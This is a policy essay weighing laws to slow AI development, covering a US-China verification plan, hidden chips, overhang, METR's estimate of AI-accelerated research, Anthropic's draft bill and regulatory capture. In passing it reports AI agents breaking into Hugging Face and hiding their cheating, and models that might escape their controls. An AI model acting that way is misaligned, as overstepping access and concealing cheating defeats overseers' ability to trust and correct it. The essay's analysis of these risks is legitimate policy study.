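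Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explained the agreement in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Neither government trusts the other, so each has to be able to detect cheating. They would start with new chips, which come from a handful of factories in places that one or the other can influence. Inspectors would make sure the factories sell only to licensed customers. The governments would then trace existing chips by checking sales records and looking for data centres, and move them to licensed sites that both can monitor. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. Companies could keep training and selling models at these sites, but only up to a capability limit, which both countries would raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s, the countries would stop raising the limit at roughly the level of the best human experts and use systems at that level to work on alignment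 for several years.

China might accept an enforced tie because it is losing the race and a tie would improve its position. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave another reason in a podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published. A nuclear weapon is very unlikely to turn on its owner, he said, but an AI system might, so each country has a selfish reason to hold back. He compared the arrangement to the US-Soviet alliance in the Second World War, when officials planned together constantly while Soviet spies stole Manhattan Project secrets.

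*Introducing Plan A* argues that the countries should finish within a decade or two, since arms-control agreements don't last. START and its successor, which expired in 2026, limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, and the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Methods and chips would also keep improving until a small laboratory could train a dangerous model.

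Amodei sets a similar condition. According to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), he said he would be open to a verifiable pause if it was "truly global" and included China, but he thought this unlikely. Until then, he wants democracies to pace their own companies while export controls, action against distillation and better security slow China down. In the earlier example, this means lowering r so that s can fall too. But this plan might make an agreement harder to reach, because Chinese leaders could see the limits on American AI companies as temporary and the limits on China's chips as permanent.

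Verification looks technically achievable for large data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, used deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concluded that governments could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes requires special-purpose hardware inside each site. Kokotajlo's team expects the initial equipment to cost less than $10 billion and to add at most 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

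Hidden chips are the bigger worry. Plan A predicts that the governments would find 98.5% of existing chips. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025, so the 1.5% left hidden there would equal about 30,000 H100s. If each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they would take more than two and a half years to train a model the size of Larch's successor, which takes 10^27 operations.

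That result depends heavily on the 1.5%. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million because there are no reliable records of smuggled sales. If China concealed half of the median estimate, it would have 330,000 hidden chips and could train the same model in about three months. Those chips would use hundreds of megawatts of electricity, which would be hard to hide at one site but easier to hide across 20. A hidden project would also benefit from better methods. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every eight months, then after two years even the 30,000 chips could match the successor in about four months. Plan A would require companies to publish their research, so the hidden team could read about these methods. Plan A estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, but *Additional research for Plan A*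 acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about such projects.

Even with perfect inspections, the United States and China would still have to agree on who ends up ahead. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A attracts China by giving its companies access to American methods and time to catch up, and that these same terms would make the agreement unacceptable in Washington. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. This conflict seems a more serious obstacle than the hidden chips, because better equipment can't remove it. It might shrink if both governments came to fear losing control of AI more than they feared each other.

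Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at between 5% and 20%, and Kokotajlo thinks there would be about a 15% chance of catastrophe even if it did. He now favours regulating American companies first and inviting China to match the rules afterwards, since slowing American research would slow Chinese research too. Until China accepted, the American lead would shrink.

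## Effects on safety research and on later progress

Even if no rival caught up, a law that slowed capabilities research would probably slow safety research too. The extra time would make AI safer only if safety research slowed less than capabilities research did.

### When a slowdown helps

A law that slows AI research increases the amount of safety work done before superintelligence arrives only if it slows safety research less than capabilities research. Suppose the law cuts capabilities research to a fraction s of its former speed and safety research to a fraction q. If superintelligence was T years away, it is now T/s years away, so safety researchers do q/s times as much work before it arrives as they would have done without the law. With s = 0.5 and q = 0.4, they have twice as long but do a fifth less work.

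A slowdown can increase the amount of safety research done before superintelligence arrives and still not leave enough time to finish it. In an earlier example, superintelligence was six years away and alignment research needed ten. A law that halves the speed of capabilities research extends the six years to 12. If q is 0.6, safety researchers complete 7.2 years' worth of work in that time, which is more than six but less than the ten needed. They finish in time only if q is at least about 0.83.

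During a complete pause, s is zero, so any safety research is a gain as long as capabilities don't leap ahead afterwards. Nobody has measured s or q for any of the proposed laws.

### Would safety research stall?

Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability research at the non-profit EleutherAI, argued in September 2023 that a pause would badly hold back safety research. Engineers make things safe by building them, watching them fail and fixing them. A pause would interrupt this by confining alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. She compared this to the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose system to study and worked instead on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments. She thought most of the results were useless or misleading, and she expected a pause to bring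 another such "winter".

Belrose also predicted that governments would make safety researchers get approval for experiments that might advance capabilities. Safety research and capabilities research are hard to separate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as alignment research and helped make chatbots useful enough to sell. A law that exempted alignment research might therefore let through much capabilities research as well, but without the exemption it would lower q.

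No government imposed a pause, so her forecast of a winter remains untested. Some of her supporting claims can be compared with what happened, and the record is mixed. She was right that newer models would teach researchers things GPT-4 couldn't. For example, safety teams now read a model's written reasoning to catch it cheating, a method that became much more useful after companies began training models to reason at length in 2024. (A compute threshold might not have stopped those models, since the new training mattered more than size.)

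Belrose also expected AI to improve gradually unless a pause disturbed it, because each increase in computing power brings a smaller improvement than the last. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. She wanted research to continue so that researchers could learn from each generation of AI, and faster progress gives them less time to do so, even though it isn't the sudden jump she feared. Her confidence that training would tend to remove secret plans also looks less justified now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face and tried to hide their cheating.

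A pause now would also hinder safety researchers less than a pause in 2023 would have. They would have models that can do a large share of a programmer's work and many observed failures to investigate, but they couldn't study problems that appear only in stronger systems.

### Carlsmith's alternative to a single pause

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, replies to this kind of objection in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He thinks the main purpose of restraint is to leave time for alignment research on real AI systems. He therefore dislikes the idea of one long pause after which the race resumes as before, and would rather have a standard for each level of capability. Developers would stop at each level until they met its standard, then move to the next level.

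Under this scheme, Larch could train its successor model, and safety researchers could study it for as long as they needed before Larch trained a bigger one. The researchers would always have the most advanced approved model, so q could stay close to 1 while s fell. Carlsmith also wants AI systems to do much of the alignment research, since human researchers are scarce and slow, so the rules would have to leave enough chips to run them. He expects the first few years of extra time to be the most valuable, because researchers would begin with the easiest improvements.

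Some advocates of a halt would use the time differently. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book on the danger of superintelligence, would use it to enhance human intelligence until people are clever enough to solve alignment. It hardly matters to them that a ban would hamper research on today's models. Carlsmith thinks biological enhancement would take more than a decade, and he doubts that governments could keep a ban in place for several decades.

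Carlsmith's scheme answers Belrose's objection in principle, but somebody has to decide when a developer has met the standard, and regulators don't yet have a good test for loss of control. The Sanders–Casar bill would begin as the kind of pause Belrose criticised and become more like Carlsmith's scheme after the new department published its rules. If that took years, safety researchers would have to work with models from before the pause until then.

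The timing of a slowdown matters too. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues for moving slowly through "critical windows", the levels of capability at which work to reduce risk does the most good. A slowdown that comes too early is partly wasted, because the models don't yet show the problems researchers need to solve. But a government that waits for the ideal moment may miss it.

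### Do governments get wiser?

Extra time might also let legislators learn about AI and regulators hire inspectors. Landau-Taylor called it a "strange and unjustified assumption" that society would be better prepared in 2032 than in 2027. He argued that American government had been getting less competent for a long time. He wrote that an Eisenhower administration would have handled a world-changing technology better than an Obama administration, and an Obama administration better than a Biden one. If the decline continued, a delay of five or ten years would leave the decisions to a less competent government.

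Landau-Taylor saw no reason to expect superintelligence soon. If he did, he would want it to come earlier, before institutions decayed further. Since nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive or when government will recover, he thought that trying to make the two coincide was guesswork and that people should work on improving institutions instead.

But a government can get worse in general while learning about one subject. In 2022 no American state had a law on frontier models, and by 2026 California, New York and Illinois had one. Outside evaluators have also started to work inside AI companies. However, the White House's sudden controls on Mythos and Fable did not suggest growing wisdom, and Landau-Taylor is right that time alone doesn't guarantee improvement. A three-year delay starting now would move decisions from President Trump to an unknown successor, who might handle them better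 or worse. But his argument has little force against technical research, because a good method for detecting deception in a model works regardless of who is president.

### Overhang

Overhang is the stock of unused chips and methods that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. A pause on training large models would not by itself stop anyone from making chips, and companies would keep buying them to serve customers.

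*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year. If usable compute kept growing that fast during a two-year pause, the first training run afterwards could use 16 times as much compute as the last one before it. For comparison, GPT-4 probably took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. Without the pause, Larch would have trained an intermediate model after one year, using four times as much compute as its last, and its safety researchers could have studied that model for a year before moving on to the larger one.

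Such a pause may also gain less time than its length suggests. Leave better methods aside, and suppose that superintelligence needs a training run 1,024 times as large as any so far. With fourfold growth, that is five years away. If the government bans large runs for the first two of those years while chips go on accumulating, it is still five years away. The ban has delayed the intermediate models but not the dangerous one. Slower chip-building makes the jump smaller and the delay longer:

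| Growth of usable compute during a two-year pause | Size of the first run afterwards | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 16 times the last one | None |
| Twofold a year | 4 times | 1 year |
| 1.3-fold a year | 1.7 times | 1.6 years |
| None | The same | 2 years |

Each row assumes that fourfold growth resumes when the pause ends. The 1.3-fold row shows roughly what would happen if companies spent only enough to keep replacing old chips, based on Belrose's figure that performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years.

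A pause on training therefore works much better with limits on chips or data centres. Belrose complained in 2023 that most proposals left hardware alone. This is less true now, since Sanders has a separate bill to freeze data centres and Plan A begins with the chip factories. A pause would also reduce demand for chips somewhat, because companies wouldn't need as many if they couldn't train larger models.

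The government could also lift the limit in stages. If it let the maximum size of a run double every three months, the sixteenfold increase would take a year, and researchers could examine three intermediate models along the way. Belrose doubted that politicians would lift the limit in such an orderly way. She expected that ending the pause would become a partisan fight, and that rivals' gains during the pause would add to the pressure to end it quickly.

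### How far better methods depend on compute

Improvements in methods can also accumulate during a pause. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, it would fall eightfold in two years. A training run with 16 times the compute would then match one with 128 times the compute using the old methods. Carlsmith calculates that at this rate a developer with a tenth of a paused leader's compute could catch up in a little over two years. But he expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause, partly because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments.

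Gundlach and colleagues provide some evidence for that expectation. Ho and colleagues had estimated that better methods made the training of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of that gain, Gundlach's team trained small models and removed well-known improvements one at a time. Together, the improvements they tested made training less than ten times as efficient at that scale.

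They then tested whether the savings grow with the size of the training run by comparing Transformers, the design behind today's chatbots, with an older kind of network called an LSTM. The Transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the compute budgets of 2023 gave a 352-fold saving. A change in how developers divide compute between larger models and more training data gave a further 3.7-fold saving. Together, these two changes made up 88% of the progress the team could account for, counting every doubling equally.

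If the best methods help mainly in large runs, a limit on compute also slows the improvement of methods. Gundlach and colleagues draw this conclusion and list regulation among the possible causes of such a limit. They add that researchers may not recognise a valuable method until they try it at scale. This dependence on scale would mostly help a pause, because fewer methods would accumulate. But it could also make the end of the pause less predictable, since a method that cut the compute needed by a factor of eight in small experiments might cut it by a factor of 30 in the first large run.

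The evidence has serious limits. The models in the scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than modern models have, and the 352-fold figure lies far outside the range the team tested. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding and uses a simple model to show what it could mean. Economists usually treat capability as the quality of methods multiplied by training compute, so better methods can raise it without limit even if compute is fixed. In the paper's extreme alternative, better methods stop helping once their quality matches the amount of compute. With 10 units of compute, raising the quality of methods from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 20 adds nothing more. If the supply of compute were frozen, progress would then eventually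 stop, even if researchers kept finding better methods.

However, the paper suggests another explanation. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large runs *because* compute was growing quickly. If a law froze compute, they might look for methods that work well on the chips they have. The historical data can't show which explanation is right, because compute grew throughout the period. If the second is right, a limit on compute would slow research at first but lose some of its effect as researchers adapted, as American stem-cell scientists did after 2001.

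### AI that speeds up AI research

AI now does part of AI research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how this affects the pace of research at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

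The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier speed, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster.

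Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress, which it defines as twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this project, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already crossed this threshold. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. Cotra added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. One company's results on tasks with clear answers are limited evidence for that forecast, and the lower figure for the whole industry would imply a longer wait.

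Karthik Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration is due to AI. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that researchers who produce more ideas need more chips to test them, so a company whose researchers speed up will buy more chips for experiments. He uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress = (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

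If AI doubles the effective labour of Larch's researchers and Larch doubles the chips they use, progress doubles. The extra labour alone would have raised progress by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so AI accounts for less than half of the gain. Tadepalli reaches a similar result for Anthropic and concludes that regulators should favour limits on research compute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is consistent with labour not being the only constraint. It reports an eightfold rise in the lines of code each engineer produces per day, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

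The formula also suggests that a shortage of chips could help safety if safety research depends less on chips than capabilities research does. If a data-centre moratorium left Larch with half the research compute it would otherwise have had, capabilities research would run at 0.5^0.45, or 73% of its former speed. With an exponent of 0.2 instead of 0.45, safety research would run at 87%, so q would be greater than s. But if Larch took chips from its safety team to protect its capabilities research, q could easily fall below s. A law could prevent this by reserving a share of research compute for safety work, though the company might then relabel some of its other research as safety.

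METR's finding makes a slowdown more valuable if AI speeds up capabilities research more than safety research. If AI made capabilities research twice as fast and safety research 1.3 times as fast, then without regulation researchers would do only 65% as much safety work per step of capability as before. A rule that returned capabilities research to its old speed but let safety researchers keep their AI assistants would raise this to 130%. If AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, the amount of safety work per step stays the same, but people still have fewer years to write laws and train inspectors. Nobody has published an estimate for safety research comparable to METR's.

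The acceleration also makes a slowdown harder to achieve. If a new agency took two and a half years to write its rules, an industry moving at twice its 2025 pace would make what used to be five years' progress in that time. A law that then halved the pace would only restore that of 2025. Officials may also notice the acceleration late, because it happens inside companies. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) addresses the worry that governments may act too late to restrain AI, and analyses the events that could leave them unable to do so.

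Overhang could also become worse. If AI researchers kept working through a two-year pause and halved the compute needed for a given result every four months instead of every eight, their methods would become 64 times as efficient instead of eight times. With 16 times the compute as well, the first training run after the pause would be equivalent to one about a thousand times as large as the last run before it. Because better methods depend on large experiments, a pause might prevent most of this improvement, but only if the law limited those experiments too. A pause on runs above 10^25 operations would still allow Larch to run 1,000 experiments of 10^24 operations each, which together would use as much compute as its planned successor.

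## Who gains power from heavy regulation

A law could put power in the wrong hands even if it slowed AI without giving China the lead or holding back safety research. Some critics expect the largest AI companies to benefit, because strict rules would drive out smaller competitors. Others worry more about the power of the officials who would enforce the rules. Exempting small companies would protect competition but would not limit the officials' power.

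### Why rules can favour large companies

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the firms it should restrain. American aviation is a classic example. Until Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly where. Between 1950 and 1974, it received 79 applications to start a scheduled domestic airline and granted none. An AI licensing agency would have a different purpose, but it could also decide which companies may compete.

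Rules can favour large firms even if nobody lobbies for that, because much of the cost of complying is the same for a company of any size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluations, lawyers and extra security cost each developer $20 million a year. That is less than 1% of the research budget of a firm that spends $3 billion a year, but 40% of a startup's $50 million budget. Waiting is also harder for the startup. If it spends $4 million a month and a review takes six months, it needs another $24 million from investors before it can sell anything.

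The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, provides some evidence that regulation can favor large companies. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and their outside suppliers of services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and the market became 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

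Small suppliers may have failed because websites trusted Google's lawyers more, and not because they couldn't afford to comply. A hospital choosing an AI model under a strict new law might similarly prefer Larch to a startup it had never heard of.

A cap on training, by contrast, restricts the leader most. If nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 operations, Larch would have to cancel its next model, while a smaller rival could keep training larger models until it reached the limit. But Larch would also have less to fear from newcomers, since none could overtake it by training a much larger model. It could keep selling its current model and save the cost of building another.

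### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a confidential draft of an AI safety bill. The company confirmed this and said the draft represented the framework it had published in June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Within days, critics accused Anthropic of threatening startups and of protecting itself from the government.

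David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, made the first accusation. He thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objected to the threshold of 10^25 operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reported that leading models now take about 10^27, a hundred times as many.

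Sacks is right that the threshold is low. If a chip that performs 10^15 useful operations a second rents for $4 an hour, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $11 million, which many startups can raise. However, Anthropic's June framework also has revenue and research spending tests that exempt smaller developers. Huxiu's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026), a Chinese business analysis, applied those tests and found that only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI would qualify today. If Congress kept the tests, the startup with the $11 million model would be exempt. Sacks did say "eventually", and more companies will pass the dollar limits as the industry grows, unless Congress raises them. His objection is more convincing against the Sanders–Casar pause, which uses the same threshold but doesn't exempt small developers.

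Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July after publishing their discussion draft. If officials at the Commerce Department learned that Larch's new model might escape its controls, under Anthropic's draft they would have to ask a federal court to block it and show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The judge would owe no deference to the department or to the independent evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm Larch, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft didn't tell the judge to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

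The evaluators might not be much of a check either. They could certify themselves, and the developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could make the rules stricter.

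States couldn't fill the gap, because the draft would override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court to block a frontier model. But Hashim found the draft better than the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on security and on AI that automates AI research.

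Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company would revise the language on preemption. He said the damage threshold came from California law, and that the draft left the government's national security powers and export controls in place. He argued that courts should apply a meaningful standard because officials could abuse a power to halt models. Mowshowitz (2026) disagreed in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, arguing that the government should be able to block a model first and defend the decision in court afterwards, because some AI accidents might be irreversible. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz judged the draft not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden.

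Amodei distanced himself from the draft in December. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, he said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that he hadn't read it, and that his team had gone beyond its task and written preemption language that was too broad. He also said Anthropic's position on regulation hadn't changed.

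The draft is better evidence that a large company wants to limit enforcement against itself than that it wants to destroy startups. Capture that weakens enforcement is the greater problem for safety advocates, because a law that made Larch's models almost impossible to block wouldn't slow AI at all, while one that kept out small rivals might slow it a little. But Anthropic had a reason to fear officials. Huxiu reports that the government had blacklisted the company after it refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for surveillance and lethal weapons, and that Anthropic later won in court.

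### Do companies want to be regulated?

Some large AI companies ask for regulation, but usually for mild rules. This suggests that heavy regulation wouldn't mainly protect them, since they would then have reason to ask for it. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it said the law would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and it praised the exemptions for smaller companies. Anthropic therefore gave up little by supporting the law, but because of the exemptions, the law also did little to keep out competitors.

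Amodei's proposed waiting period is a harder case for the critics, because it would delay the companies with the best models, including his own. The critics can answer that it might also protect those companies from one another. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less, so AI companies that want to slow down together may need an exemption. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accuses them of wanting one so that they can "form a cartel". An agreement among five leading companies could raise prices as well as reduce risk. A law avoids some of this danger, since Congress decides the terms and the companies can't quietly change them.

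*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks has suggested using product liability instead of government approval. Under strict liability, a company pays for the damage a defective product causes even if it wasn't careless. Regulators would have less power than under an approval system, so companies would have less reason to capture them. But the threat of a lawsuit might not make companies careful enough, since a startup with $50 million can't pay for $1 billion of damage and nobody could sue after human extinction.

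Most of the industry's election money has gone to opponents of strict rules. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed mainly by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It supports light federal rules that would override state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's frontier safety law. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections in 2026 to help candidates friendly to AI. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, a group co-led by Brad Carson that supports stronger safeguards. The group paid for advertisements supporting Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the ten-year ban on state AI laws.

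These early sums include more than nine dollars for lighter regulation for every dollar from Anthropic. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047. The companies evidently expect to lose from heavy rules, contrary to the capture argument that they stand to gain.

But companies that fail to stop a law can still use money to shape it. Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving Congress, complained in December that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and use political committees to fund politicians. He doubted that Congress would ever "bite the hand that feeds it", Newsweek reported. Companies can also gain this influence without any bribery. Congressional offices have asked Anthropic for legislative language, for example. Few people in Congress know how to write rules for frontier models, and those who know best often work for the companies that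 would have to obey those rules.

### What enforcement would require

To enforce a limit on training, officials have to know who owns enough chips to break it. A developer can rent chips from a cloud company, so cloud companies would have to check who their customers are and report large training runs. The Commerce Department proposed a rule like this for foreign customers in January 2024. A domestic limit would require similar checks on Americans.

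Inspectors might also need to enter data centres. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner objects, though they don't have to show evidence of a crime to get one. The Court allows inspections without a warrant in some closely regulated industries, such as mining. A law on AI could use either approach, but inspectors who copied a company's records could see its trade secrets and perhaps its customers' private conversations.

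Tracking AI chips would be less intrusive if it revealed only where they are. The Chip Security Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would have required exported AI chips to have some way of verifying their location. Nvidia objected to the related idea of building remote off switches into chips, because hackers might learn to use them.

The amount of surveillance needed depends heavily on where the government sets the computing limit. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 13,000 chips if each performs 10^15 useful operations a second for 90 days. Very few customers rent that many, so officials could ignore almost everyone else. But if the computing needed for a given ability halved every eight months, it would fall 512-fold in six years, and 25 chips would then be enough. Many universities and small companies have that many, and a government that wanted to keep the same ability out of reach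 would have to watch all of them.

Some advocates of a ban already propose limits at this scale. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The treaty would also restrict research that could make superintelligence easier to build. Better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs, so a long ban without limits on research would become steadily harder to enforce.

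A slowdown of a few years avoids much of this, because officials could set a high limit, watch a few dozen data centres and leave everyone else alone. This is a reason to prefer a short slowdown to a permanent ban, even for someone who thinks both would reduce the risk from AI.

### Civil liberties and free speech

Civil-liberties groups disagree about AI regulation, partly because they fear different uses of power. The American Civil Liberties Union opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which would have protected companies that use biased or intrusive software. But in March 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology and the software organisation Mozilla led a letter urging the commerce secretary to protect openness in AI. Greg Lukianoff, who heads the free-speech group FIRE, told a House subcommittee the same year that overregulation could limit AI as a tool for increasing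 human knowledge. Groups like these may support strict rules on police use of AI and still oppose rules on what anyone else may train or publish.

Whether a law violates the First Amendment depends on which activity it restricts. A limit on training compute is probably the easiest to defend, because it applies to the use of machines regardless of what the resulting model might output. Developers could reply that training is a necessary step in producing speech, but courts have often upheld rules that affect speech incidentally if they serve an important purpose and don't restrict much more speech than necessary.

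Publishing a model's parameters is closer to speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician represented by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, challenged rules that required a licence to publish encryption software. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, holding that source code was speech. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it isn't a binding precedent, and the government then loosened the rules. Another appeals court agreed in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. People can read source code, but nobody can learn much by reading billions of parameters, so a judge might treat the two differently.

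Courts also have not settled whether a model's answers count as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that its chatbot's output was speech.

Restrictions on research papers would be the hardest to impose. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. To block a paper on making AI training more efficient, the government would have to argue that the paper was comparably dangerous, although thousands of people might use the same method for harmless purposes.

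### Could regulation make AI more dangerous?

In *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (July 2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn listed reasons to expect regulation to make extinction more likely. First, legislators would probably aim at the wrong problems, so safety researchers would waste time on compliance. Second, regulation tends to favour whatever officials can easily recognise and measure. A standard test from a well-known institution would count for more than an unusual idea from an independent researcher, even if the idea were better. Third, heavy rules can send the work elsewhere, which reduces the regulator's influence. Fourth, the companies doing most to advance AI would have the most power to shape the rules.

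Anthropic's draft is a good example of the final problem. Research might also move abroad, but a shortage of chips would make this harder than 1a3orn suggests. Regulation since 2023 has been better aimed than 1a3orn expected, since SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois deal directly with catastrophic risk. But a coalition bill on actors' voices and copyright could leave a safety team with more paperwork and no better way to control its models.

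The bias towards measurable work seems hard to avoid, because an agency needs evidence it can defend in court. Regulators could reduce this bias by accepting several kinds of evidence and paying for research that developers don't need for approval.

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued that officials have little reason to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly harm foreigners and future generations, but strong reasons to please organised groups at home and compete with other countries' militaries. He expected governments to restrict private AI while continuing to build weapons and tools for predictive policing and propaganda. Regulation might then slow AI overall but speed up its most dystopian uses relative to the rest. He cited nuclear technology as a precedent, since governments built enormous arsenals while strictly regulating civilian nuclear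 power.

Tabarrok also warned campaigners that the laws they win could end up working against their goals. Environmentalists won powerful laws in the 1970s, including one that requires federal agencies to review the environmental effects of their projects. He wrote that these reviews now obstruct clean energy, while oil and gas projects have exemptions and large companies cope better with the procedure than small ones. He argued that AI safety advocates shouldn't expect to do better, because many of their proposals also rely on permits.

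His claim that no government would seriously consider regulating misalignment now looks wrong, since members of Congress have proposed banning superintelligence. But his concern about the military looks stronger after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. If a president could refuse Larch a licence to train its next model, he might grant it only if Larch removed its limits on military surveillance. By refusing, Larch would risk losing much more than a government contract. A law could reduce this danger by giving the decision to an independent agency, requiring it to publish its reasons and allowing a quick appeal. It could also apply the same limits to government laboratories, though presidents would resist that.

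Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, replied to Tabarrok that supporters of regulation already knew it often failed, but thought the danger of leaving AI unregulated was greater. Although he didn't want more regulation in general, he wanted companies, at a minimum, to be required to tell the public what their internal systems can do and explain why they expect those systems to behave safely. This would give officials little power to punish anyone, and outsiders could check the companies' arguments. He would also have welcomed a pause, partly because a simple rule is harder for companies to capture than a complicated one.

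Another supporter of a pause answered the fear of totalitarianism by arguing that advanced AI would itself make totalitarianism more likely, and that people needed time to prevent this. A government or company with obedient superintelligence wouldn't need many human police officers or soldiers, who can refuse orders. So even someone who mainly fears state power might accept inspections of a few dozen large data centres, if the alternative were a race to build such a system. Monitoring every university with 25 chips would be much harder to justify.

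## Weighing the cost of delay against the risk

Even a rule that gave nobody dangerous powers would delay any benefits of advanced AI. Economists and philosophers have built several models that weigh this delay against the risk. Their conclusions range from stopping AI immediately to speeding it up, and most of the disagreement comes from a few assumptions.

### The break-even point

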